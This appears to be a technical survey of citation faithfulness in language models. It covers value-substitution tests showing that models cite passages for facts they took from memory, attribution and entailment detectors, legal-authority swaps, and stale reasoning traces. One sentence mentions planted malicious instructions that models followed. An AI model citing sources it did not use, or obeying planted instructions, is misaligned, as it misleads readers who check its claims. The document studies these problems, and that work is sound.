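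### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

Some systems take a finished text and look for sources to attach to it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with having the model cite as it writes, on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for all but one method. The table gives correctness, then coverage, in percent. Correctness combines the precision and recall of the citations, measured against the dataset's reference citations. Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response.

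| Dataset | Simple retrieval, citing while writing | Simple retrieval, citing afterwards | Advanced method, citing while writing | Advanced method, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 31.9 / 34.0 | 34.0 / 62.0 | 20.5 / 37.2 | 42.2 / 74.8 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 16.7 / 57.7 | 9.3 / 78.0 | 12.1 / 65.2 | 11.5 / 78.2 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2 / 80.2 | 27.2 / 81.4 | 27.2 / 97.0 | 25.9 / 98.9 |
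| FEVER (claims to verify) | 76.9 / 70.2 | 67.1 / 75.4 | 93.7 / 27.2 | 76.6 / 74.4 |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage in all eight comparisons, though by less than two points on REASONS. Citing while writing scored higher on correctness in six, but in three of those the difference was under 1.5 points. Its largest advantage, on FEVER, came from a method with very low coverage. The two approaches were much closer on FEVER with simple retrieval.

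Some of the numbers are puzzling, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. Saxena and colleagues define recall and coverage in nearly the same way, yet on FEVER the advanced method that cites while writing has a recall of 88.1% and a coverage of 27.2%. On ALCE, citing after writing with no retrieval reached 88.1% correctness, far above any method that used retrieval.

Human raters also preferred citing afterwards, finding every claim properly supported in 78% of outputs, compared with 69% for citing while writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards as the default for high-stakes uses, which is reasonable if the aim is to help readers check claims. But their scores compare citations with reference lists, and the raters judged whether the citations supported the claims, so the study doesn't measure whether the model used what it cited.

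A program that matches finished text with documents will attach the same citation to a sentence whether the model read the fact or remembered it. In the FEVER test, the sentence came from the dataset, so the program was citing sources for a claim the model hadn't written. Wallat and colleagues call citations of this kind unfaithful "by design". The program may happen to pick the document the model used, but the citation doesn't record that use. Slobodkin and colleagues' method instead chooses the passages for each sentence before the model writes it.

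When a citation is added matters less than what information is available to the method that adds it. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that analyse the model's attention patterns or other internal activity to trace sources after the answer is complete. ContextCite also works afterwards, by deleting parts of the context. Such methods can find evidence of what influenced an answer because they examine the model as well as the text it produced.

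## Changing the cited fact or authority to see whether the answer follows

One test of citation faithfulness is to alter the relevant information in the cited document. Wallat and colleagues left this test for later work, and Abbas and colleagues ran one like it in a paper from November 2026. They changed a fact in the passages, asked the question again, and checked which version the model gave.

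### One question, asked twice

One of their questions is when the first Apple iPhone was made. The test has five steps:

1. The model receives the question and five passages from a search, and writes an answer with citations.
2. A program looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. Here it is the year 2007.
3. The program checks that the number isn't also in the question. If it is, the case is useless, because the model could still read the original number there after the edit.
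4. The program replaces 2007 with a false year, 1967, everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
5. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, and cited two passages. The date is wrong but matches the passages, so the answer counts as coming from the context. When asked about the Seljuk Empire, with passages edited to give 1866, the same model answered that the empire began in 1037 and again cited two passages. The edit had removed 1037 from all the passages, so this answer counts as coming from memory.

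Abbas and colleagues discarded answers that contained neither year, which made up 19–24% of the records, depending on the model. They also discarded answers that contained both years, unless the answer gave the edited year with an objection to it. For example, when asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the edited year, 2029, with a warning that the source might contain an error.

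That is probably the best response to a doctored document. Abbas and colleagues count it as coming from the context, because the model reports what the passages state. Qwen2.5-14B responded this way 140 times, in about a quarter of its records, while the other five models did so six times combined.

Three annotators judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the program's labels. When a majority of them agreed, their verdict matched the program's label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the program attributed the answer to the context and the annotators attributed it to memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how to classify objections, which matters for this model because leaving out the 140 answers with objections would raise its share of answers from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

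### How often the remembered value came back

The main test used 800 questions from ASQA, the dataset of ambiguous factual questions that ALCE also uses.

| Model | Claims with a clear result | From memory | Claims from memory that carried a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
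| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models, perhaps because larger models store more facts. Other factors also affect it, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest in size. All six models are small by current standards, and Abbas and colleagues didn't test whether the trend holds for larger ones.

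The four models above 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory and 93–98% of the claims that followed the passages, so a reader can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two kinds of claim apart. These models could cite correctly when they followed the edited passages, and 86–99% of those cited claims pointed to a passage containing the value. No citation for a claim from memory could do this, because the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage.

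The method works only if the answer and the passages share a number. About 70% of the ASQA answers met this condition, but only 16.5% did on a dataset that asks for long explanations and 21.8% on one that asks for lists. On those two datasets, 4.5% and 2.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's tested claims came from memory, which amounts to four claims and three claims. The results don't measure how often models rely on memory for names, causes or arguments.

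### Larger edits, higher rates

In the main test, the false year was 18 to 40 years from the true one. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The model wrote its original answer before the program edited anything, so the size of the edit can't have affected where that answer came from. The increase must therefore come from how the model responds to the edit. A model may have taken 2007 from the passage the first time, then answered from memory after the edit because 1807 was too implausible.

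Abbas and colleagues accept this and say the test measures resistance to contradicting evidence rather than the source of the original answer. They think the smallest edits come closest to measuring what they want. But small edits can cause the opposite error. If a model recalled a year without much confidence, it may switch to the year in an edited passage when the two are only three years apart, and the test will then attribute the original answer to the passage. The rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the original answers came from memory.

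Adding worked examples to the prompt also affected the result. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. Varying the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

The program puts the same false year in every passage that contained the true one, so the test can show that an answer relied on the passages but not which one it relied on. If passages 2 and 4 both give 1967 and the model cites passage 2, it may still have taken the year from passage 4. Putting a different false year in each passage could show which one the model used, but the passages would then contradict each other, which would change the task.

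### Years left in the titles

The first version of the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text. If the model answered 2016, it might have taken the year from the title, but the program counted the answer as coming from memory.

Human checking exposed the mistake in an early round, when annotators disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 answers. The mistake caused 15 of those disagreements. Abbas and colleagues then edited the titles as well and dropped cases in which the question contained the value.

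| Model | Questions | Rate with titles left alone | Rate after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lists | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |

The error had roughly doubled the rates on ASQA and inflated those on the other two datasets even more. It had also made the five results look alike, which Abbas and colleagues at first mistook for a stable finding across datasets.

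Even the corrected edit may leave other clues in the passage. A passage that now dates the first iPhone to 1967 might still mention that its successor came out in 2008. A model could infer from this that 1967 is wrong, and its answer would then rest partly on the passage even though the program classified it as coming from memory.

### Why the Command R+ figures are higher

The planted-text experiment on Command R+ gave rates of 12%, 55% and 57%, each higher than most of the rates above. In an appendix, Abbas and colleagues give three reasons for the difference.

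Most importantly, the experiments count different things. Wallat and colleagues counted how often the model cited planted words, while Abbas and colleagues counted how often it still gave a fact that the passages no longer contained. A model that takes every fact from the passages but chooses its citations by matching words would do badly on the planted-text test and perfectly on the value-substitution test.

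Abbas and colleagues also point out that the highest Command R+ figures come from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, not to estimate how common it is.

Their third reason, which they consider the most important, is the mistake with the titles. That mistake explains why their own uncorrected rates of 12–22% overlapped with the bottom of the Command R+ range. It doesn't explain the high Command R+ rates, because Wallat and colleagues added text and so had no old value to remove.

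The two tests can also give similar figures by coincidence. Khan and Bhuyan ran the planted-text test on Qwen2.5-7B and got 2.9–14.8%, a range that includes the 8.2% from value substitution on the same model.

### Predicting the result without an edit

Value substitution requires the model to answer every question a second time, from documents with false values. Abbas and colleagues tested whether less demanding methods could predict which claims came from memory, using the substitution results as the correct labels.

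Each method's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the method measures | Average AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to an entailment model | 0.51 |
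| How much the claim's probability changes when passages are deleted | 0.59–0.67 |
| How the model's predictions for the whole sentence change without any passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| How its predictions for the disputed token change without any passages | 0.79 |

In the last method, the model processes its answer up to the disputed year twice, once with the passages and once without, and the program compares the model's two predictions for the next token. Suppose that with the passages, the model gives the correct year a probability of 97%, both for a famous year and for an obscure one. Without them, it gives the famous year 80% and the obscure year 5%. The passages raise the log probability by ln(0.97/0.80) = 0.19 for the famous year and by ln(0.97/0.05) = 2.97 for the obscure one. The famous year is more likely to have come from memory because the passages raised its log probability less.

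Averaging over the sentence dilutes this difference, because only one of about a dozen tokens differs. The difference disappears if we look only at the run with the passages, where both years have a probability of 97%. In the experiment, measurements taken only with the passages present were no better than chance for five of the six models. The sixth was the smallest, with only six claims from memory.

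A working system would score somewhat below the AUROC of 0.79, because it would have no indication of which number was in dispute. When the program had to check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

### Why deletion is less informative than substitution

Deleting a passage changes the answer little when the model already knows the fact or can find it in another passage. For example, if two of five passages about the iPhone give its release year as 2007 and an evaluator deletes one, the model can still read the year in the other. Replacing 2007 with 1967 in both passages avoids these problems, because an answer based on the passages will then differ from one based on the model's memory.

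ContextCite's random deletions partly solve the problem of duplicates. Suppose any one of *m* sentences is enough to support an answer, the model doesn't know the fact, and each trial keeps each sentence with probability 1/2. When a given sentence is present, the answer always has support. When it is absent, the answer has support unless all the other copies are missing too, which happens with probability (1/2)^(m−1). The average effect of that sentence, which is roughly the weight that ContextCite's linear model gives it, is therefore

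1 − [1 − (1/2)^(m−1)] = (1/2)^(m−1)

A single sentence gets a weight of 1, each of two copies gets 1/2, and each of three gets 1/4. Deleting one sentence at a time would instead give every copy a weight of 0. But if the model remembers the fact, both methods give every sentence a weight of 0.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how duplicated facts affect ContextCite's scores in long documents with charts and tables. When a fact appeared in more than one place, its gold location scored about a third as high as the location of an unduplicated fact. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of one unduplicated fact.

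Yuan and colleagues also covered up parts of the pages and asked four models the questions again. When they covered only the gold location of a duplicated fact, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every known copy, 20–53% did. For 41–56% of the answers, covering only the gold location would have suggested that the model didn't need the fact, but covering every known copy changed the answer. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all four. Yuan and colleagues note that even covering every copy can't show which one the model read.

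In tests by Abbas and colleagues, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions per claim. Deleting one passage at a time had an AUROC of 0.541. The margin of error was about 0.1, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

Trinh and colleagues found much the same in a more direct test. They gave models three passages from their extra training data and three from text they hadn't trained on. They then adapted ContextCite and three other attribution methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

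Deleting part of the context works much better as a test when nothing else could have produced the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in documents and examined cases where the model followed them. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. The model wouldn't have responded that way from memory, so removing the instruction changed the response.

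### What the model knew and what it used

Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages detects claims the model makes from memory better than deletion does, but it mostly measures whether the model knows the fact. Abbas and colleagues checked this by asking Qwen2.5-7B the questions without any passages.

| | Kept the remembered value after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
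|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without passages | 29 | 191 |
| Could not give it without passages | 6 | 199 |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory when it had memorized the fact (13.2% compared with 2.9%). But it still followed the edited passages for 87% of memorized facts. A detector that flagged every memorized fact would therefore catch 29 of the 35 claims from memory, but 191 of its 220 flags would be wrong. The best signal's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when only memorized facts were included.

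In the six cases in the bottom left of the table, the model gave the original value only when it had the edited passages. Other details in the passages may have triggered recall of that value, or the edit may have left in a clue to it.

Methods that examine a model's internal activity might do better, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test them. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) trained classifiers to identify the source of an answer. When memory and context could both supply the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context, so it wasn't simply detecting whether the model had stored the fact. But because both sources give the same answer in these cases, the answer can't confirm that the classifier picked the right one. Checking would require intervening on those same questions, for example by changing the value in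 the context.

### When a warning is worth giving

Suppose a system adds a warning to claims that a detector flags as suspicious. The warning is useful when a claim came from the model's memory, but it wastes the reader's time and casts doubt on a sound citation when the claim came from the passages.

Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost *c*. Let *p* be the detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are right. Each warning then saves *c* with probability *p* and costs 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average gain is

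pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if

p > 1/(1 + c)

More than 1/2 of the warnings must be right if the two errors are equally bad (c = 1), and more than 1/4 if a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning (c = 3).

The highest precision in the experiment was 45%, on Qwen2.5-14B, so out of 100 warnings, 45 would be right and 55 wrong. The net gain would be 45 − 55 = −10 with c = 1 and 3 × 45 − 55 = 80 with c = 3. When the errors were weighted equally (c = 1), warnings didn't help on any of the six models. With c = 3, they reduced the total loss by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% on Llama, but didn't reduce it on the other three.

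With a missed claim from memory counted five times as heavily as an unnecessary warning, the detector reduced the total penalty by 46% on Qwen2.5-14B. Warning on every claim would already reduce it by 20%. The calculation seems to leave out the answers in which the model objected to the passages, and 20% of the remaining claims came from memory. For 100 of these claims, the penalty would be 20 × 5 = 100 without warnings and 80 with a warning on every claim, because 80 of the warnings would be unnecessary.

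Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to use. That is right if missed claims and false warnings are equally harmful, but the answer depends on *c*. A missed claim might be far more harmful than a false warning in a hospital, for example, and about as harmful in a trivia app.

### The contradiction that the entailment models missed

Abbas and colleagues' explanation does not account for the entailment model's AUROC of 0.51. They argue that checks for support are bound to fail because a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer.

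In principle, the argument is sound for ordinary documents that agree with the model's memory. A perfect verifier would accept the answer whether the model had read it or remembered it, so its AUROC for telling the two apart would be exactly 0.5.

But this experiment used edited passages. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, the cited passage contained the remembered value in none of the 35 cases. When it followed the passages, the cited passage contained the reported value 96.5% of the time. A perfect verifier should have distinguished the two groups of answers easily, since even a program that only searched the cited passage for the number would have had an AUROC of about 0.98.

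The entailment model, restricted to the cited passage, scored 0.53. It gave claims from memory a higher average support score (0.33) than claims that matched the passage (0.21). Abbas and colleagues point out that the entailment model received the contradicting text but failed to detect the contradiction. The result therefore shows that this model missed a wrong number, not that a citation agreed with a remembered answer.

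Three other entailment models did little better. Across all four verifiers and all six language models, AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.65 and averaged 0.53. The verifiers may have relied on the shared topic and wording and given too little weight to a single number. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a description of a fact-checking competition, reports that numerical claims are harder for language models to verify than other claims. None of the four verifiers was a large modern model, and a stronger one might detect the contradiction.

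An evaluator could test this argument by having a verifier score the original answers against the original passages, and using the results of the edit to label which answers came from memory. If the argument is right, even a very good verifier should be close to 0.5.

A better verifier could catch a model that repeats an outdated figure from memory while citing a document that gives the current one.

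### Changing the law that a verdict rests on

Legal reasoning usually names the statute or precedent behind a decision, and a reader may assume that the decision depends on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In three of their four tasks, they kept the facts the same and changed the legal authority or category that the model had to apply:

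- For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, they asked whether the facts violated Article 8 (private and family life), then whether they violated Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).
- For US Supreme Court opinions, they asked whether the case concerned criminal procedure, then whether it concerned economic activity.
- For confidentiality agreements, they asked whether the contract contained one obligation, then whether it contained another.

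The models named the correct authority in 66.7–100% of their responses, but the prompt told them to name it, so this mostly measures whether they followed instructions. Their verdicts changed much less often.

| Task | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 31–59% | 21–53% |
| Supreme Court | 30–77% | 33–67% |
| Contracts | 43–50% | 50–67% |

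The figures for all cases are hard to interpret because the facts of a case may violate both articles or neither, so the same verdict can be right both times. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which exactly one of the two answers should be yes. A model that always answered correctly would change its verdict in all of these.

An unchanged verdict in this second group means that one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't show why. The model may have ignored the authority, or it may have considered it and made a mistake. Suppose a model gets each question right with probability *a*, and its errors on the two questions are independent. Its verdict changes if both answers are right or both are wrong, so the probability of a change is

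a² + (1 − a)²

On the contracts, the most accurate models got 76.7% of the main questions right. At that accuracy, the formula predicts that they would change their verdicts in 64% of the cases where they should. They did so in 67%, so ordinary mistakes could explain the cases they missed. Random guessing would change the verdict in 50% of cases, and with only 10 to 12 usable contracts per model, 67% isn't clearly different from 50% either.

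The human rights results are better evidence that some models neglected the article in the question. Qwen3-8B was 88.9% accurate in the main test. At that accuracy, the formula gives an expected rate of 80% for changing the verdict when it should change, but the model did so in only 48% of those cases. The 80% figure assumes that the model was equally accurate on both articles and on the selected cases.

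To measure how often verdicts change without good reason, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the human rights question without changing its meaning or the article. This changed 14–23% of the verdicts in the five models tested, compared with 31–59% when they changed the article. The models were therefore responding to more than the wording, though for some of them random instability could account for nearly half of the changes seen with a different article.

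Another control replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing. This changed 10–52% of the human rights verdicts, and for both Qwen models the placeholder changed more verdicts than the real article did. These changes can reflect sound reasoning as well as instability. Nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist, so a careful model should change every finding of a violation to "no violation".

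Most results come from 30 cases per model, so the margins of error are wide. Qwen3-14B changed 31% of its human rights verdicts, with a 95% interval from 14% to 48%. The samples are too small to rank most of the models, but in all of them there is a gap between how often the model names an authority and how often it changes its verdict.

How often a model mentions the authority is also a poor predictor of whether its verdict will change. Sadhu and colleagues used each model's internal activity to estimate when its verdict had settled, then checked whether the model named the authority again after that point. On the Supreme Court opinions, Qwen3-14B always named it again but changed only 30% of its verdicts. A reconstructed version of Legal-Δ, a model trained for legal reasoning, never named it again but changed 70%.

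In the fourth task, CaseHOLD, the model reads an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case, and chooses which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. The models changed their answers for only 0–22% of the excerpts in which a program had found a name to replace.

The models may have used the evidence despite this low rate. Suppose an excerpt explains that a landlord must itemise any damage before keeping a tenant's deposit, and then cites a case. If only one of the five statements is about deposits, the model can choose it from the surrounding text, whichever case is cited. The case name is then redundant, just as either passage is when two passages both give 2007.

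The name might also help a model remember the case from training, so a model that gives the same answer without it may be relying more on the excerpt. To test that, an evaluator would have to rewrite the excerpt so that a different one of the five statements became correct.

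## When the evidence changes after the reasoning has been written

Abbas and colleagues changed the passages before the model began its second answer. But in many systems, a model reasons over some documents, the system stores the reasoning trace, and a later step writes the answer. If a document changes before that last step, the trace and the document can support different answers. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (Li, Shi and Li, 2026) creates such conflicts to test whether the answer follows the trace or the document.

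### Two versions of the evidence, four pairings

Li and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each one, a language model proposed a false answer of the same type as the correct one, such as another city for a city, and a program replaced the correct answer with it throughout the gold paragraphs. Each question then had an original version of the evidence, E₀, and an edited version, E₁. The researchers kept a question only if a model that read each version separately gave the answer that version contained. That left 683 questions from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue.

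The model under test then wrote one trace from each version, r₀ from E₀ and r₁ from E₁, and answered from all four pairings of evidence and trace. In one HotpotQA question, the edit changes the birthplace of Jimmy Fallon, an American television host:

| | Trace r₀, written from the original | Trace r₁, written from the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence E₀ | Both give the original birthplace | Evidence gives the original, trace the false one |
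| Edited evidence E₁ | Evidence gives the false one, trace the original | Both give the false birthplace |

Only the two pairings where the trace and the evidence disagree can show which one the answer follows. Google's Gemma4-E4B read the edited passage and wrote a trace that concluded with the false birthplace. Li and colleagues then restored the original passage and had the model answer in two ways. One answer repeated the false birthplace from the trace, and the other gave the birthplace in the restored passage.

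### Continuing the old reasoning or making a separate call

A reasoning model normally writes its trace in a separate "thinking" section. In the first arrangement, *continuation*, Li and colleagues rebuilt the original prompt with the current evidence in it, put the stored trace in the thinking section, closed that section, and had the model answer immediately. In the second, a *separate answer call*, they sent the question, the trace and then the evidence to the model in a new request with thinking switched off. The trace and evidence were the same in both arrangements, and the model did no further reasoning in either.

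OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the current evidence in 24.0% of the HotpotQA conflicts when using continuation and 78.0% when using a separate call. The table shows how often three models followed the current evidence, including when the separate call listed the evidence before the trace and when the separate call included distractors.

| Dataset and model | Continuation | Separate call | Separate call, evidence before trace | Separate call, with distractors |
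|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 70.8% | 71.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 37.8% | 73.9% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 28.8% | 45.5% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 62.1% | 41.8% | 41.3% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% | 59.5% | 22.9% | 52.7% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7% | 40.7% | 13.5% | 25.3% |

The separate call raised the rate by 29.9 to 60.6 points. When the trace and the evidence agreed, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points.

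Much of the difference comes from the order of the text. In continuation, the trace comes right before the answer, whereas in the ordinary separate call the evidence does. Moving the evidence ahead of the trace removed 60–91% of the separate call's advantage for Gemma and Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, it removed only 13% on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue, so the rest must come from the other two differences, where the trace is placed and how the instruction is worded. Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning raised the rate of following the evidence by 3 to 8 points, rather than making the model follow the trace more.

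Distractors barely changed the rate for Gemma on HotpotQA, but they lowered it by 21 points for gpt-oss-20b on MuSiQue. With distractors, Qwen3-14B followed the stale trace more often than the evidence on both datasets, even with a separate call.

Some answers that agree with the original passages may come from memory, but answers that agree with the edited passages probably don't. On HotpotQA, when the edited passage was the current evidence, gpt-oss-20b followed it 16.3% of the time with continuation and 71.7% of the time with a separate call. The gains from using a separate call ranged from 25 to 59 points for the three models, so memory can't explain the effect.

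Memory may still have made the stale trace harder to override. With a separate call, Qwen3-14B followed the original HotpotQA passages in 72.7% of conflicts and the edited ones in 47.5%. When the passages were the edited ones, the trace contained the true answer, which would match the model's memory. But the edited passages may also contain leftover clues to the true answer that the automatic checks missed, such as a translated or partial name.

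### Why deleting the trace misses the difference

A common way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to delete the trace and see whether accuracy falls. Li and colleagues did this with the same questions and traces. The results for gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, with gold evidence only, were:

| Trace supplied with the current evidence | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Trace that agrees with the evidence | 96.7% | 96.2% |
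| No trace | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Trace that contradicts the evidence | 24.0% | 78.0% |

Deleting a trace that agreed with the evidence lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both arrangements, so an evaluator who ran only that test would conclude that the answer depends equally on the trace in both. Across the three models and two datasets, the effect of deletion differed between the arrangements by at most 4.7 points, but the rates of following the evidence differed by at least 29.9 points.

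The reason is that the trace and the evidence both contain the answer. The same redundancy exists when a passage is deleted but the model already knows the fact.

Deleting traces that *contradicted* the evidence would have revealed the difference. According to the table, removing the stale trace would raise agreement with the evidence by 68 points with continuation, but by only about 14 points with a separate call. The problem is therefore less with deletion itself than with testing it only where the trace and the evidence agree.

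### How much the last line matters

Li and colleagues also gave two Qwen models parts of their own traces, along with the full evidence. These are the shares of MuSiQue answers that exactly matched the reference:

| Part of the trace supplied | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 29.9% | 35.9% |
| Last line only | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| Everything except the last line | 21.4% | 32.2% |
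| None | 18.2% | 25.6% |

The last line alone added nearly as many points as the whole trace. Li and colleagues conclude that the answer stage draws mainly on the conclusion of the earlier reasoning, which fits the smaller model's results well. For Qwen3-14B, however, the trace without its last line still added 6.6 points, compared with 10.3 for the whole trace. The earlier lines probably contain much of the same information, so the last line is sufficient for most of the benefit but not necessary for it.

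A wrong conclusion in the trace can also override evidence that is still in the prompt. Li and colleagues took questions that four Qwen models had answered correctly and replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, even though the prompt still contained the full evidence.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar effect in school mathematics problems. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave the right answer 95% of the time when a worked solution had wrong steps but ended with the right answer, and only 40% of the time when the steps were right but the final line was wrong.

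In another of Garcia's tests, Qwen2.5-32B was given correct steps with a wrong final line, and it recovered the right answer in 94% of cases. Model size helped much less with stale traces. With continuation, Qwen3-32B still repeated the stale conclusion in 65.6% of the HotpotQA conflicts. One likely reason is that the steps in Garcia's solutions contradict the wrong final line, so a capable model can notice the mistake, whereas every step in a stale trace leads to the outdated answer.

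False evidence can also influence a reasoning trace well before its conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, took the openings of 20 traces influenced by a false claim and moved them into prompts without that claim. Typically, the first third of a trace was enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not.

### Better evidence helps most before the reasoning

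If the answer depends mainly on a conclusion the model has already written, improving the evidence afterwards should help less than improving it beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the distractors at different stages. For Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, the shares of exactly matching answers were:

- 35.0% with the full context, including distractors, at both stages;
- 39.5% with the full context for the reasoning and only gold evidence for the answer;
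- 47.0% with only gold evidence at both stages.

The answer stage had the same evidence in the last two cases, so the extra 7.5 points came from writing the trace without distractors. All six models in this comparison showed the same pattern on MuSiQue. Removing the distractors only at the answer stage raised their scores by 1 to 8 points, and removing them at both stages raised their scores by 11 to 15.

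Part of that gain comes from truncation. Li and colleagues cut long MuSiQue contexts to 12,000 characters, which removed at least one needed paragraph from 171 of the 2,000 full contexts but from none of the gold contexts. Without those questions, the figures for Qwen3-8B were 36.6%, 41.1% and 47.8%, so the conclusion holds.

This supports the order used in Evidence-Augmented Reasoning, where the model selects quotations before it reasons. But it doesn't show how much a model would gain from selecting paragraphs itself, because human annotators chose the gold paragraphs. A model that selects the wrong paragraph first may write a wrong conclusion that is hard to correct later.

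To measure how hard this is, Li and colleagues had models write reasoning traces from distractors alone, then gave them the gold evidence. They compared the two arrangements on 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had answered wrongly under both when it had only distractors.

| Correction | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Add gold evidence, keep the old trace | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| Write a new trace from gold evidence | 49.8% | 49.7% |

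With a new trace, the two arrangements corrected the same share of answers. The choice between them mattered only while the bad trace remained.

### What this means for staged pipelines

An evaluator might give the last stage of a pipeline gold evidence to find out whether poor retrieval is causing its errors. LitTraceQA has a setting of this kind. The test can be badly misleading if the pipeline also passes along a trace from an earlier, worse search. gpt-oss-20b could correct about half of its errors if it reasoned from the gold evidence from the start, but it would correct only 4.1% if it continued the earlier trace. An evaluator who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the model reasons poorly even from good evidence.

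A correct answer does not prove that the answer stage used its evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model in the study, had a reasoning trace and the full evidence for 1,205 HotpotQA questions. Removing all the evidence at the answer stage changed only 6.9% of its answers, and accuracy went from 62.5% to 63.7%. A pipeline could therefore show perfect evidence next to a correct answer even though the answer stage would have given the same answer without that evidence.

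Those answers may still have relied on the evidence indirectly, through a trace the model wrote from the same documents. Indirect reliance is enough only if the documents never change. If a later stage adds, corrects or withdraws a document, the answer may still rest on the earlier evidence.

The effect of removing evidence from the last stage also depends on what the trace contains. Without that evidence, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 50.9% to 37.6%. Only about half of its traces contained the correct answer, compared with 87% of DeepSeek's.

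### Asking for a check or reasoning again

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to check its old reasoning. Li and colleagues added an instruction to Qwen3-14B's prompt to compare each step with the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. They also tried a new reasoning call, which presented the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong. On the HotpotQA conflicts, the results were:

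| Method | Followed the stale trace | Followed the current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Continuation with an instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% |
| New reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% |

New reasoning came close to the 90.2% accuracy of the model's original reasoning on the same passages. It roughly doubled the generated text, from 77 to 145 tokens per answer, including the old trace.

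This was a hard test of the instruction, because the instruction came before the stored trace and the model had to answer as soon as the trace ended. The model wrote only about nine tokens on average, too few to compare anything step by step. The result shows that such an instruction doesn't change an immediate answer, but a model with space to carry out the check might still succeed.

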